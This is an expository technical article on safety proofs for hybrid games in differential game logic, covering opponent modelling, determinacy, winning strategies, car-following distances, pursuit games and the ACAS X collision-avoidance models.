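# Worst-case opponents in hybrid game safety proofs: what to do when no controller can win

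## What a hybrid game proof says about the opponent

In a hybrid system, discrete decisions and continuous physical motion affect each other. For example, a car's computer decides several times a second whether to brake, and between decisions the car's motion follows a differential equation. A hybrid game is a hybrid system in which two players make the decisions separately. The controller is the player whose safety we want to prove. The opponent, such as another driver or pilot, makes all the other choices.

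*Differential Game Logic* (Platzer, 2014) presents dGL, a logic in which one can write a hybrid game like a small computer program and then prove which player can win it. The players are traditionally called Angel and Demon. Here, Angel is always the controller and Demon is always the opponent. A safety proof in dGL shows that Angel can avoid harm against any moves the game allows Demon to make, so much of the work of a good proof goes into describing what Demon can do.

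Demon can represent uncertainty as well as a hostile opponent. Platzer distinguishes true competition, as between two teams of football-playing robots, from analytic competition, in which one robot does not know the other's goal and so must allow for anything the other can physically do. In a forestry example from *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2026), Angel is a forest department that must keep predators and prey above minimum numbers, and Demon is the uncertainty about when the department can next release animals. Angel wins by adding enough of both to bring the populations to equilibrium, where they stay however long it is until the next release.

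A hybrid system without players can record that there are two choices but not who makes them. Platzer's lecture slides, *Hybrid Systems & Games*, use the example of a cart that two parties push, each forwards or backwards. A proof about such a system has to treat all choices alike, showing either that every combination of pushes is safe or that some combination is. Neither kind of proof answers the question people have about a car following another, because the first requires safety even when the follower accelerates into a braking leader, and the second holds if the leader gets out of the way.

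### A car following another

Two cars drive in one lane. The follower's front bumper is at position x and its speed is v; the leader's rear bumper is at y and its speed is w. The follower is Angel, the leader is Demon, and safety means x < y. One round of the game looks like this:

```
1   b := ⊗;  !(−D ≤ b ≤ C);
2   a := *;  ?(−B ≤ a ≤ A ∧ (v = 0 → a ≥ 0));
3   t := 0;
4   {x' = v, v' = a, y' = w, w' = b, t' = 1  &  t ≤ T ∧ v ≥ 0 ∧ w ≥ 0}^d
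```

The pattern is that of a single-car game by Bohrer and Platzer (2020), in *Constructive Hybrid Games*, with a leader added.

In line 1, Demon chooses any value for the leader's acceleration b. The part after the exclamation mark is an opponent test, which Demon fails, losing at once, if b is outside the range from −D (hardest braking) to C (strongest acceleration).

In line 2, Angel chooses the follower's acceleration a, and her choice must pass the test after the question mark, which uses her own limits, B and A. Without the last condition in that test, a follower at rest could choose to brake, and time would stop for both cars because line 4 allows no motion in which v drops below zero.

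Line 3 resets a clock. In line 4 the cars move. Each car's position changes at the rate of its speed, and its speed changes at the rate of its chosen acceleration. The formula after the & sign must hold throughout the motion, so the round lasts at most T seconds and neither car reverses. If a car brakes to a standstill, the round ends there and both players choose again. The small d at the end lets Demon choose how long the motion lasts.

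Demon also decides, after each round, whether to play another. The complete safety claim is

`Pre → ⟨(line 1; line 2; line 3; line 4)^×⟩ x < y`

where Pre describes the starting states: positive constants, no car moving backwards, and a gap that is large enough for the speeds.

Most constructs of dGL come in pairs, one for each player:

| What the player decides or risks | Angel | Demon |
|---|---|---|
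| the value of a variable | `x := *` | `x := ⊗` |
| which of two games to play | `α ∪ β` | `α ∩ β` |
| how often to repeat a game | `α*` | `α^×` |
| how long a motion lasts | `{x' = f(x) & Q}` | `{x' = f(x) & Q}^d` |
| losing at once if Q is false | `?Q` | `!Q` |

Two more constructs involve no decision. `x := e` sets x to the value of e, and `α; β` means that α is played first, then β. The notation with ⊗ and ! follows *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2025). The right-hand column is convenient but not strictly needed, because all of Demon's constructs can be defined from Angel's using the dual operator, the small d, which swaps the two players' roles inside a game. For example, `α ∩ β` is short for `(α^d ∪ β^d)^d`, and `!Q` is short for `(?Q)^d`.

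The goal x < y refers only to the end of the play, but it covers every moment of the drive because Demon controls how long each motion lasts and how many rounds are played. If the cars ever touched, he could stop the motion at that instant, decline another round and win. Platzer describes giving Demon control of time as a common and cautious modelling device. In reality neither driver controls time, but the follower has no reason to expect favourable timing.

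The order of the lines also matters. As written, Angel sees b before she picks a. If lines 1 and 2 were swapped, she would have to pick an acceleration that works against every b. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, chose this harsher order for two aircraft and even let the intruder change its acceleration many times before the other aircraft can respond. They did so because ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, tracks an intruder's position and velocity but not its acceleration.

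### Who can win, and from where

A winning strategy is a rule for choosing moves that achieves a player's goal whatever permitted moves the opponent makes. The rule can take into account what has happened so far. Platzer gives a simple example with two robots on a line that start close together and at equal speed. In every round, the first robot accelerates or brakes, and the second, whose goal is to stay close, copies it, so the distance between them never changes.

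The formula ⟨α⟩P is true in a state if Angel has a winning strategy from there to end the game α with P true. The formula [α]P is true if Demon has such a strategy for the same game. Each player controls the same moves in both formulas, which differ only in whose winning strategy they describe. A player's winning region is the set of states from which that player has a winning strategy, so ⟨α⟩P describes Angel's winning region. In the car game, this region consists of combinations of positions and speeds. B and D are the only constants that affect it, because the follower can do no better than brake at B in every round until she stops, and then stay stopped, while the leader can do nothing worse to her than brake at D.

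Papers differ in which player they call Angel and which they call Demon, and a reader who misses this will reverse the players' roles in a theorem. Kabra and colleagues make the controller Angel. Cleaveland and colleagues state their theorems in the form P → [α]Q and put the protected aircraft's choices inside the dual operator, so the aircraft plays Demon's part. A plain ?Q outside that operator then constrains the other player, Angel. Bohrer and Platzer use "Angel" for whichever player is currently choosing. Translating between these conventions is mechanical, since [α]P is equivalent to ⟨α^d⟩P.

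Platzer proved that hybrid games are determined: from every state, exactly one of the players can win, Angel for a goal P or Demon for its opposite. As a formula,

`[α]¬P ↔ ¬⟨α⟩P`

In the car game, this means that from any state either the follower can ensure that x < y or the leader can ensure that x ≥ y. If Angel has no winning strategy, then Demon has one, a specific plan for causing a collision that we can look for and examine.

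Determinacy depends on the rule that neither player may repeat a game forever. In `⟨(x := 0 ∩ x := 1)*⟩ x = 0`, Demon sets x to 0 or 1 in each round and Angel decides when to stop. If Demon always picked 1 and Angel could ask for another round forever, neither would win. Since Angel must eventually stop, Demon wins by always picking 1, unless x starts at 0 and Angel stops before the first round.

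The theorem does not show which player wins. Working backwards from the goal can take transfinitely many steps, so dGL relies on axioms and proof rules instead. The theorem prover KeYmaera X checks such proofs, and finding them has become much easier. Kabra and colleagues had the language model GPT-5 propose proof steps to KeYmaera X and correct itself after failures. GPT-5 found proofs for all five of their case studies. The prover's own automation could solve none of them, and one had taken a human expert three days. However, Bohrer and Platzer make the general point that one has to trust the specification, because a flawless proof of the wrong theorem establishes nothing about the real system. If the game misdescribes how other drivers behave, KeYmaera X cannot detect the mistake.

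### The opponent test

The test !Q is the main tool for limiting Demon, and two axioms suffice to work out its exact effect. The axiom for tests is

`⟨?Q⟩P ↔ (Q ∧ P)`

Angel wins a test on herself if she passes it and P already holds, since a test changes nothing in the state. The axiom for duality is

`⟨α^d⟩P ↔ ¬⟨α⟩¬P`

With the roles swapped, Angel can reach P exactly if she could not reach "not P" in the original game. Now let α be the test ?Q:

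1. `⟨!Q⟩P` is `⟨(?Q)^d⟩P` by definition.
2. By the duality axiom, that is equivalent to `¬⟨?Q⟩¬P`.
3. By the test axiom, with ¬P in the place of P, that is equivalent to `¬(Q ∧ ¬P)`.
4. By ordinary logic, that is equivalent to `Q → P`.

The formula `⟨!Q⟩P` is equivalent to `Q → P`. *Refining Constructive Hybrid Games* (2020), a companion paper by Bohrer and Platzer, gives the same reading. When the opponent has to pass the test Q, Angel wins by proving P under the assumption that Q holds.

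A test on Demon, the opponent, is therefore an assumption of the proof, whereas a test on Angel is a condition that the proof must show she can meet. When followed by a goal P, line 1 of the car game means "for every b, if −D ≤ b ≤ C, then P", and line 2 means "there is an a within the follower's limits such that P".

If Q is false, "Q implies P" is true whatever P is. A Demon who breaks the rule hands Angel the win, even if the two cars are a heap of scrap at the time. Suppose, to have numbers, that the leader can shorten a gap of g metres at one stroke by d metres, with 0 ≤ d ≤ 3, and that the follower can do nothing about it:

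`⟨d := ⊗; !(0 ≤ d ≤ 3)⟩ g − d > 0`

This is true exactly if g > 3. If we tighten the rule to 0 ≤ d ≤ 2, it is true exactly if g > 2. The follower now wins from a gap of 2.5 metres, though her car is no better than before. If a real leader takes away 3 metres from that gap, the cars will still crash, and the theorem will still be correct because that play counts as a win for Angel.

In general, if a rule Q′ is tighter than Q, meaning that Q′ implies Q, then "Q implies P" implies "Q′ implies P". Every state that was winning under Q is therefore still winning under Q′, and often there are more. But the theorem is weaker, because it doesn't cover opponents who keep Q but break Q′. The most extreme rule is `!false`, which nobody can keep. Angel wins from every state under it, but the theorem is worthless because it covers no opponents.

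A repaired proof also contains assumptions about Demon outside the tests, where they are easier to miss. The condition w ≥ 0 in line 4 is one, since Demon controls that motion and may not let it continue into states where the condition fails. The precondition is another. Limiting Demon's choices is also an assumption. In Platzer's robot game, the first robot can only accelerate or brake at full strength, and the copying strategy would not protect against a robot that could brake harder than its pursuer.

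### Too much caution

Conservatism is the loss of situations that can be proved safe, or of useful behaviour, caused by guarding against moves the opponent would not make. It takes two forms, which require different kinds of vigilance.

In the first form, Angel has no winning strategy. Without the condition w ≥ 0 in line 4, the leader can reverse as fast and as far as he likes. The follower cannot reverse, so Demon backs into her and wins from every starting state. This result is mathematically correct but useless for designing a car. Similarly, Cleaveland and colleagues note that no strategy can save an aircraft from an intruder that is strictly more manoeuvrable, so their models bound the intruder's vertical acceleration.

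The second form is harder to notice because the proof succeeds. Suppose we restore w ≥ 0 but make D so large that the leader can stop almost on the spot. The follower can still win by standing still, or by staying so far back that she can always stop short of the leader's current position, but in city traffic other cars would keep filling that gap. The winning region is so small that a controller confined to it is of little use on a road. Bohrer and Platzer point out that a carelessly designed safety theorem has trivial solutions of this sort, such as a car that never moves. To rule them out, they require the same strategy to stay safe and reach a destination.

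A region may also be small because of the analysis rather than Demon's rules. Exact winning regions are often infeasible to compute, so Kabra and colleagues compute a safe part of the region, which can be smaller than the whole. They also suggest analysing the game from the other player's side, which gives an upper bound on what Angel can win. If the two bounds are far apart, the first thing to improve is the analysis, because tightening Demon's rules would weaken the guarantee unnecessarily. Another source of excess caution is the scoring in dGL, where Demon wins whenever Angel loses. *Semi-Competitive Differential Game Logic* (Butte and Platzer, 2025) and *Three-player Differential Game Logic* (Butte, 2026) develop versions for players whose goals overlap.

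The kind of guarantee determines how far one may tighten the rules. A robust guarantee means that no harm occurs, whatever the opponent does within its physical limits. Its opponent tests may therefore include only those limits, such as the strength of the leader's brakes.

Under a blame-based guarantee, harm can occur only if someone other than the controller has broken a stated duty. The tests on the opponent may also include traffic rules, so a lead driver who reverses on a motorway can cause a collision without making the theorem false.

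## Showing that the controller cannot win, and finding out why

When an attempt at a safety proof fails, either Demon wins the game or nobody has found Angel's strategy yet. Only the first case needs a repair, but a stalled theorem prover looks the same in both. A crash in simulation doesn't distinguish them either, because it shows only that one controller lost to one opponent, and another controller might have avoided the crash by braking earlier.

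Determinacy helps here because if Demon has a winning strategy, no strategy for Angel can win, including those nobody has thought of. One therefore tries to prove `[α]¬P` as well as `⟨α⟩P`. Platzer describes a proof as a certificate that a winning strategy exists, and this holds for either player.

If Demon can win from even one permitted starting state, `Pre → ⟨α⟩P` is false, but removing a few such states from Pre may make the formula valid. Showing that no controller can win from any permitted starting state requires a proof of `Pre → [α]¬P`.

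### The boxed-in car

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) calls an action absolutely safe if no accident can ever follow it. The paper introduces Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules about who is responsible for a crash, and begins by showing why absolute safety is impossible. A car in the middle of a motorway, surrounded by other cars, has no way out, so nothing it does can ensure that none of them will hit it.

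To turn this into a game, let Angel drive the middle car and Demon all the others. Suppose the gaps to her left and right add up to 3 metres and all the cars have equally good engines and brakes. Demon has the cars on either side copy her braking and accelerating, so that they stay alongside. The right-hand car keeps its lane while the left-hand car drifts towards her at 1 m/s. Angel can steer to shift free space from one side to the other, but she cannot create any. After t seconds, 3 − t metres of free space remain, and after 3 seconds there is none. Certificates for a forced collision often use a quantity like this, which shrinks at a known rate whatever Angel does.

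Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject the obvious repair, which is to forbid the starting state, because every motorway with more than two lanes leads to this situation and the car would have to stay in the parking lot.

A robot can be in the same position with only one other agent nearby. In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) mention a robot that has stopped in a corner when another vehicle deliberately runs into it. Their models limit the speed of moving obstacles, but this does not help a robot that has nowhere to go.

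### The faster pursuer

A robot (Angel) with a top speed of 2 m/s is on open ground, and an agent (Demon) with a top speed of 3 m/s is chasing it from 30 metres away. Suppose both choose a direction and a speed every 0.1 seconds, and the agent has to choose without knowing the robot's choice.

Demon's strategy is to move the agent at full speed toward the robot's current position. In one round, the agent gets 0.3 metres closer to that position and the robot gets at most 0.2 metres away from it, so the distance between them falls by at least 0.1 metres a round, or 1 metre a second. Once the distance is below 0.3 metres, the agent goes to the robot's last position and stops there. The robot is then at most 0.2 metres away, which for most machines means contact. The agent catches the robot within 30 seconds, and the robot can last that long only by moving directly away from the agent.

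If both can change direction at any instant, the chase becomes a differential game, in which the players steer the motion continuously. *Differential Hybrid Games* (Platzer, 2015) adds such games to dGL and proves that they are determined too, so a winning strategy for Demon is still a valid certificate that the controller cannot win.

*One Apollonius Circle is Enough for Many Pursuit-Evasion Games* (2021) also shows where the chase ends. The Apollonius circle is the set of points that both parties would reach at the same moment if they moved at full speed. Here it extends from 12 metres in front of the robot, on the agent's side, to 60 metres behind it. The paper gives a strategy by which a pursuer catches a slower evader inside the circle or arbitrarily close to it. A shelter 50 metres behind the robot would save it, because the robot needs 25 seconds to get there and the agent needs almost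 27. A shelter at 70 metres would be too far. The result assumes open ground and a pursuer that can turn freely.

When Angel has to reach a goal, Demon needs a different kind of certificate. It must be a condition that excludes the goal and that he can keep true in every round. In an example from Platzer's 2014 paper, Angel wants to stop with 0 ≤ x < 1. In each round she can either add 1 to x, after which Demon may let x grow along x' = x² for as long as he likes, or make Demon subtract his choice of 1 or 2 from x.

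Suppose x starts at 1.5. Demon can ensure that x always lies halfway between two whole numbers and is never 0.5. When he has to subtract, at most one of his options gives 0.5, and he takes the other. When Angel adds 1 and gets 0.5, he lets x grow back to 1.5. Angel therefore never reaches her range.

### Removing the opponent's freedoms

A certificate shows that Angel cannot win, but not which of Demon's freedoms is responsible. To find out, one can remove freedoms and see when Angel begins to win. The method is sound because Angel can still win from every state she could win from before Demon was restricted.

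The first test should remove all of Demon's freedoms at once, so that every other agent holds its course and speed. If Angel still cannot win, the problem is the starting states or her own limits. The 2025 paper by Kabra and colleagues gives an example, a quadcopter game in which Demon has no moves. The quadcopter always flies forward, can climb or descend, and must keep to each choice for at least a second. It loses from states just in front of an obstacle, and from a triangle of free space just past a low obstacle, where climbing takes it into a second obstacle and descending takes it into the floor.

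An airship in Platzer's 2015 paper illustrates the controller's own limits. It has to avoid obstacles in a wind of velocity v and turbulence of strength up to r, with a propeller that can produce a speed of up to p. (Platzer gives the airship Demon's part, but here it plays Angel.) If r > p, the turbulence overpowers the propeller and the airship is helpless. If p > |v| + r, it can fly against any combination of the wind and turbulence. In between, it has to see each obstacle early enough and plan a path around it. An airship with r > p needs a stronger propeller or calmer air, but in the middle range it may be enough to require that the airship see obstacles earlier.

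If Angel wins once all the freedoms are gone, the next step is to restore them and remove one at a time. For the chase, this gives:

| Freedom removed | New rule for the agent | Result for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| speed | at most 2 m/s | wins from any distance by running straight away |
| acceleration | starts at rest, gains at most 1 m/s each second | running straight away gains only 4.5 seconds, but dodging may work |
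| steering | cannot turn sharply | depends on the turning circle |
| moving second | chooses without knowing the robot's choice | still loses |
| unlimited time | must give up after 20 seconds | wins if it starts more than 20 metres away |

The robot cannot win mainly because the agent is faster. Limiting the time helps the robot only when it starts far from the agent. The agent gains nothing from moving second, because its strategy never used the robot's current choice.

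Steering is the hardest row to fill in. *Engagement Zones for a Turn Constrained Pursuer* (2025) describes the classic version of the problem, the "homicidal chauffeur" game, in which a pedestrian tries to escape from a faster vehicle that cannot turn sharply. *Deception in Asymmetric Information Homicidal Chauffeur Game* (2025) cites a result that the vehicle catches the pedestrian in finite time, under assumptions that include the vehicle being strictly faster and both sides having full information. A steering limit therefore does not guarantee escape. The outcome depends largely on how wide the vehicle's turning circle is compared with the distance from which it can make contact.

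In other games, the outcome depends on which player moves second. In the previous section's example of two robots on a line, the second robot stays close by copying the first. In Platzer's version, each robot accelerates at +1 or −1, a round lasts at most one unit of time, and "close" means a distance of at most 1. Platzer remarks that the analysis becomes more difficult if the second robot has to choose first. In fact, the second robot then loses within two rounds. The first robot picks the opposite acceleration for a full round, which moves it by 1 relative to the second and leaves them with a relative speed of 2. In the next round, it copies the second robot's choice, which keeps the relative speed at 2 and moves it another 2 in the same direction. Even if the first robot started on the other side and had to cross over, the distance is now at least 2.

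For continuous motion, this test is sometimes unnecessary. *Reach-Avoid Differential Games Based on Invariant Generation* (2018) defines two sets of safe states, which differ in who reacts to whom, and notes that they are the same under the Isaacs condition. Roughly, this condition means that neither player gains at any instant by seeing the other's choice first. It holds in the chase, where each party's velocity affects the distance separately.

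Control of time also has two parts: how long the game can last and who decides when it stops. A race-car example from Platzer shows the second part on its own. A car starts 9 metres before a mark and can drive at any speed from 1 to 2 m/s. If the opponent stops the game between the fourth and the eighth second, the car must be less than 1 metre from the mark. If the stopping time were known in advance, the controller could choose a speed to suit it. Otherwise the controller loses, because a car within 1 metre of the mark just after the fourth second cannot drive slowly enough to stay there until the eighth.

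Removing one freedom at a time can fail when Demon has several separate ways to win. If the cars around Angel's boxed-in car have to keep their lanes, the car behind can still speed up and ram her. If the car behind has to keep its distance, the car on the left can still swerve into her. With both rules in place, only the car ahead can endanger her, and she can avoid hitting it by leaving enough space. In such cases, it is easier to start with none of Demon's freedoms and restore them one by one until Angel loses.

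### Telling a hard game from a timid controller

A controller may also drive much more cautiously than the game requires. Detecting this requires knowing all of Angel's winning moves, but a single proof usually supplies only one strategy. A control envelope specifies which moves are permitted in every situation, so that Angel wins as long as she keeps to them. Kabra and colleagues compute envelopes that are as permissive as possible.

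They represent an envelope by a subvalue map, which attaches a formula to each part of the game. The formula describes states from which Angel can win the rest of the game if that part comes next. Their small example is

`⟨(((v := v + a)* ∪ (v := v − 1; a := *)); {x' = v}^d)^×⟩ x > 0`

In each round, Angel takes one of two branches. In the left branch, she adds a to the speed v as many times as she likes. In the right branch, v drops by 1 and she sets a to any new value. Demon then lets x change at speed v for as long as he likes and decides whether to play another round. Angel has to keep x positive.

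The algorithm works backwards from the goal:

| What comes next | Angel can win if |
|---|---|
| the motion | x > 0 ∧ v ≥ 0 |
| the right branch | x > 0 ∧ v ≥ 1 |
| the left branch | x > 0 ∧ (v ≥ 0 ∨ a > 0) |
| the choice of branch | x > 0 ∧ (v ≥ 0 ∨ a > 0) |

When the motion starts, v must not be negative, or Demon could wait until x falls below zero. The right branch subtracts 1 from v, so v must be at least 1 beforehand. The left branch works if v is already high enough, or if a is positive and Angel adds it to v enough times. Angel chooses the branch and needs only one to work, so the algorithm joins their conditions with "or". Here the result is the same as the left branch's condition.

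For a loop, the algorithm guesses a condition for the whole game before analysing a round. Here, the guess is the condition in the last row. The algorithm then checks that the guess implies the goal and that Angel can make it true again after every round. A wrong guess wastes time but cannot produce an unsafe envelope.

Angel uses the map by moving only to parts of the game whose formulas are true. With x = 5, v = 0.5 and a = 0, she may take the left branch but not the right. Kabra and colleagues also require that the map always give her a permitted move. Replacing the left branch's formula with "false" would leave every remaining formula describing winning states, but Angel would have no permitted move at v = 0.

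The example also shows how to prove that a map is as permissive as possible. Starting at the choice of branch, Demon wins if x ≤ 0, or if v < 0 and a ≤ 0. His condition and Angel's together cover every state, so hers cannot be any wider. If the same is true for every part of the game, her map is optimal.

The two maps distinguish caution that the controller adds from caution that the game requires. Suppose a controller takes the right branch only when v ≥ 10, although Angel's map permits it from v ≥ 1. A better controller would remove this extra restriction without any new assumption about Demon. If Demon's map shows that a move loses, the game forces Angel to avoid it. A move that neither map settles needs more analysis.

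Kabra and colleagues tested their implementation on five new control problems, and it solved each in 21 to 233 seconds. Two earlier tools, CESAR and NYCS, solved none. CESAR handles hybrid systems without an adversary, and NYCS needs a number for every constant. On CESAR's own benchmarks, the new implementation was about as fast as CESAR. On 25 randomly generated versions of the quadcopter problem, it found envelopes for 17 and timed out after 20 minutes on the other 8. NYCS solved all 25, so the 8 timeouts mean that the new implementation had not yet found a proof, not that the controller cannot win.

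In one of the five new problems, one car follows another on a highway. According to the computed envelope, the follower can win only if she is behind the leader and no faster than he is, however large the gap. The game really is that hard, because it lacks the condition from line 4 of the car game that keeps cars from reversing. Suppose that the leader drives at 29 m/s and the follower at 30 m/s, 100 metres behind, and that both can brake at almost 6 m/s². The leader brakes close to the limit and gets closer to it in every round, so the follower can never brake much harder than he does. He can therefore keep her velocity at least 0.5 m/s above his, and the gap closes within 200 seconds, by which time both cars are reversing at hundreds of metres per second.

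No controller can do better in that game, so work on the controller would have been wasted. But if cars that brake to a standstill stay there, the follower needs about 75 metres to stop and the leader about 70, so a gap of just over 5 metres is enough.

Once the cause is known, the possible repairs are:

- exclude some starting states, or improve the controller's own brakes, sensors or reaction time;
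- limit the opponent's speed and acceleration;
- exclude moves that traffic rules or observed behaviour make unlikely;
- assume that the opponent does not obstruct for ever, if the controller has a goal to reach;
- assume that the opponent also wants to avoid the collision;
- replace the robust guarantee with a blame-based one.

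## Limiting the opponent's speed and acceleration

Limits on speed and acceleration are a natural first repair, because every real car and aircraft has them. They also presume nothing about what Demon wants. Line 1 of the car game already contains one:

`b := ⊗;  !(−D ≤ b ≤ C)`

Demon may pick any number for the leader's acceleration, but Angel only has to win for the values that pass the opponent test, which is written with an exclamation mark. With a question mark, Angel would have to pass the test instead, and Demon could win by picking a value that fails it, such as b = 1,000,000.

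When Demon chooses a speed directly, as the agent did in the chase, a test on that choice is enough to limit it. If Demon chooses only accelerations, the leader's speed changes during the motion, so the limit goes after the & sign in line 4. Adding w ≤ W there would give the leader a top speed of W.

The letters stand for constants without fixed values, so a single proof covers every value the precondition allows, and engineers can choose the numbers later. In the car game, D is the constant that needs care, because a leader who accelerates only makes the follower safer.

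### The safe following distance

How much a limit on D is worth can be read off a formula that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues derive for two cars in one lane. The follower drives at speed v and the leader at speed w when the leader suddenly brakes at up to D. The follower needs a response time ρ before she brakes. In the worst case she is accelerating at A during that time, and afterwards she brakes at only B, the least braking that the formula requires of her. The minimum gap follows in four steps:

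1. During the response time, the follower covers v·ρ + A·ρ²/2 and reaches a speed of v + A·ρ.
2. Braking from that speed to a standstill takes her another (v + A·ρ)²/(2B).
3. The leader covers w²/(2D) before he stops.
4. The gap must be at least the follower's total distance minus the leader's.

`d = v·ρ + A·ρ²/2 + (v + A·ρ)²/(2B) − w²/(2D)`

If the result is negative, the formula sets d to zero. Step 4 compares only the cars' stopping positions, although they could also collide before they stop. The proof deals with this by assuming that the leader brakes harder than the follower. After their speeds become equal, the leader is slower, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the beginning or at the end.

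Take 30 m/s (108 km/h) for both cars, a response time of 0.5 seconds, A = 2 m/s² and B = 6 m/s². The follower then needs 15 + 0.25 + 80.1 metres, or about 95 metres, to stop. The rest depends on the leader:

| Leader's hardest braking | Leader's stopping distance | Minimum gap |
|---|---|---|
| no limit (stops instantly) | 0 m | 95 m |
| 10 m/s² | 45 m | 50 m |
| 8 m/s² | 56 m | 39 m |
| 6 m/s² | 75 m | 20 m |

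In the last row the cars have equally good brakes, so the 20 metres are needed only because the follower responds slowly. Every other row includes the same 20 metres plus a distance that depends on how much harder the leader can brake than the follower.

Angel can win from smaller gaps than the formula gives. In the car game she sees the leader's braking at once and can brake in the same round, so with D = 8 m/s² she wins from any gap above 19 metres. The formula's 39 metres is the gap she needs to accelerate at full strength for one more round if she has to choose first and each round lasts half a second. At smaller gaps she has to choose a gentler acceleration, and just above 19 metres she has to brake immediately.

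In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) point out that the formula fails if the follower has the better brakes. Suppose the leader can brake at only 4 m/s². The formula then gives zero, so the follower could drive with her bumper against his. But in the half second before she brakes, she gains 0.75 metres on him and becomes 3 m/s faster, and she gains another 2.25 metres before her better brakes bring her speed down to his. She therefore needs a gap of 3 metres. Comparing stopping places misses this crash because, in the calculation, she passes through the leader's car and stops behind it. The corrected formula also computes the smallest distance between the cars during braking, and uses the larger of the two required gaps.

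### The ACAS X games

A following car has to guard against only one manoeuvre by the car ahead, hard braking, but a pilot who meets another aircraft doesn't know whether it will climb or descend. The collision-avoidance system ACAS X also cannot measure the other aircraft's acceleration. Cleaveland and colleagues proved that the pilot can still avoid a collision if that acceleration has a known limit.

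ACAS X gives pilots advisories about vertical speed, such as to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The advisories are meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. For most advisories, the US Federal Aviation Administration assumes that the pilot responds with a vertical acceleration of at least g/4, a quarter of gravitational acceleration.

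The system looks up its advisories in a table so large that checking it directly would mean considering at least half a trillion cases. Earlier proofs avoided this by defining a safe region for each advisory. If the aircraft is in that region and the pilot follows the advisory, no near collision can occur. Those proofs assumed that the intruder, the other aircraft, flies in a straight line at constant speed. But an intruder's pilot who also sees the danger may well change course or speed, and could pick the same direction as the first pilot.

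In the games that replaced these proofs, Angel flies the protected aircraft and Demon flies the intruder. Leaving out some details, one round of the game with vertical manoeuvres looks like this in the notation of the car game:

```
1   advisory := ⊗;  !(the current state is in the advisory's safe region);
2   a := *;  ?(−a_max ≤ a ≤ a_max);
3   ( i := ⊗;  !(−c ≤ i ≤ c);
4     {r' = −s, h' = −v, v' = a − i}^d )^×
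```

Here r is the horizontal distance between Angel and the intruder, which shrinks at the closing speed s. The intruder is h feet above Angel and climbs at rate v relative to him. The vertical accelerations are a for Angel and i for the intruder.

Although ACAS X is on Angel's side, Demon picks the advisory in line 1 so that the proof shows that every advisory that passes the test works. If Angel picked it, the proof would show only that some advisory works. Angel then commits to an acceleration, and the loop around lines 3 and 4 lets the intruder change his acceleration as often as he likes before she can respond.

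For an advisory to climb, the safe region comes from the least that a compliant pilot would do: accelerate upwards at the minimum rate, called a_lo, until the relative climb rate reaches the advised value, and then hold it. Let H(t) be the height she gains on the intruder in this way in t seconds. The current state is in the safe region if, for every t ≥ 0,

`|r − s·t| > 500  or  H(t) − h > 100`

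At every moment, the aircraft must be far enough apart horizontally, or Angel must be far enough above the intruder. Climbing faster than the minimum rate puts Angel even higher, so that is safe too.

If the intruder flies straight, Angel wins by accelerating at a_lo until the relative climb rate is high enough. If the intruder can accelerate, she instead accelerates at a_lo + c until she reaches the advised rate, then continues at c. The intruder's acceleration never exceeds c, so the relative climb rate still increases at a_lo or more until it reaches the advised rate, and he cannot reduce it afterwards. Cleaveland and colleagues could therefore reuse the old formula for the safe region. The precondition requires that Angel be able to accelerate at a_lo + c. She must do so even when the intruder flies straight, because she cannot know that he will, so setting c too high makes her manoeuvres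 harsher than necessary.

Suppose that both aircraft are in level flight at the same height, that Angel has to get 100 feet above the intruder, and that there are no delays or limits on climb rates. If she accelerates upwards at g/4, she needs 5.0 seconds when the intruder stays level. If he follows her upwards at g/8, her acceleration relative to him is only g/8 and she needs 7.1 seconds. At a closing speed of 800 feet per second, she then has to start climbing when the aircraft are about 6,100 feet apart instead of 4,500. If he follows at g/4, she never gets above him. To need only 5.0 seconds when he follows at g/8, she would have to accelerate at 3g/8, which is what the winning strategy requires.

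An intruder who can accelerate harder than Angel can eliminate even a lead she has at the start. Suppose his limit is 3g/8, hers is g/4, and she starts 500 feet above him. He can come within 100 feet of her height in 14 seconds, whatever she does. She survives if the aircraft have passed each other by then, but not if they are flying one above the other on the same course. A general proof therefore needs the limit c.

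#### Three notions of a safe advisory

Cleaveland and colleagues built seven models in three classes, which differ in how long an advisory has to remain safe.

| Advisory must be safe | Intruder controls | Steps in proof script | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| for ever | nothing | 163 | 18 s |
| for ever | vertical acceleration | 196 | 35 s |
| for ever | horizontal closing speed | 242 | 35 s |
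| for a limited time | nothing | 540 | 112 s |
| for a limited time | vertical acceleration | 724 | 319 s |
| for a limited time, with a safe follow-up | nothing | 3,402 | 1,786 s |
| for a limited time, with a safe follow-up | vertical acceleration | 2,782 | 1,404 s |

In the infinite-time models, an advisory must keep the aircraft safe even if no other advisory ever follows. This requirement is simple to prove but impractical, because the system would have to issue strong advisories early and often, and pilots might learn to ignore them.

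The bounded-time models require safety only for a fixed number of seconds, after which the system must issue a new advisory. They are an intermediate step and guarantee little on their own. If no safe advisory exists when the time is up, Demon cannot pass the test in line 1, so Angel wins the game even though the aircraft may be about to collide.

The "safeable" models close this loophole by allowing an advisory only if it is safe for the limited time and some follow-up advisory will then be safe forever. ACAS X can therefore begin with a mild advisory and strengthen or reverse it later.

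A reversal is only safe if Angel has not climbed too fast beforehand, so these models also put an upper limit, a_up, on her acceleration relative to the intruder. To stay between the two limits whatever the intruder does, she has to keep her own acceleration between a_lo + c and a_up − c. The precondition therefore requires a_up > a_lo + 2c. With the usual values of g/4 for a_lo and g/2 for a_up, c has to be less than g/8, so the strongest theorem covers only intruders who manoeuvre less than half as hard as ACAS X expects its own pilot to.

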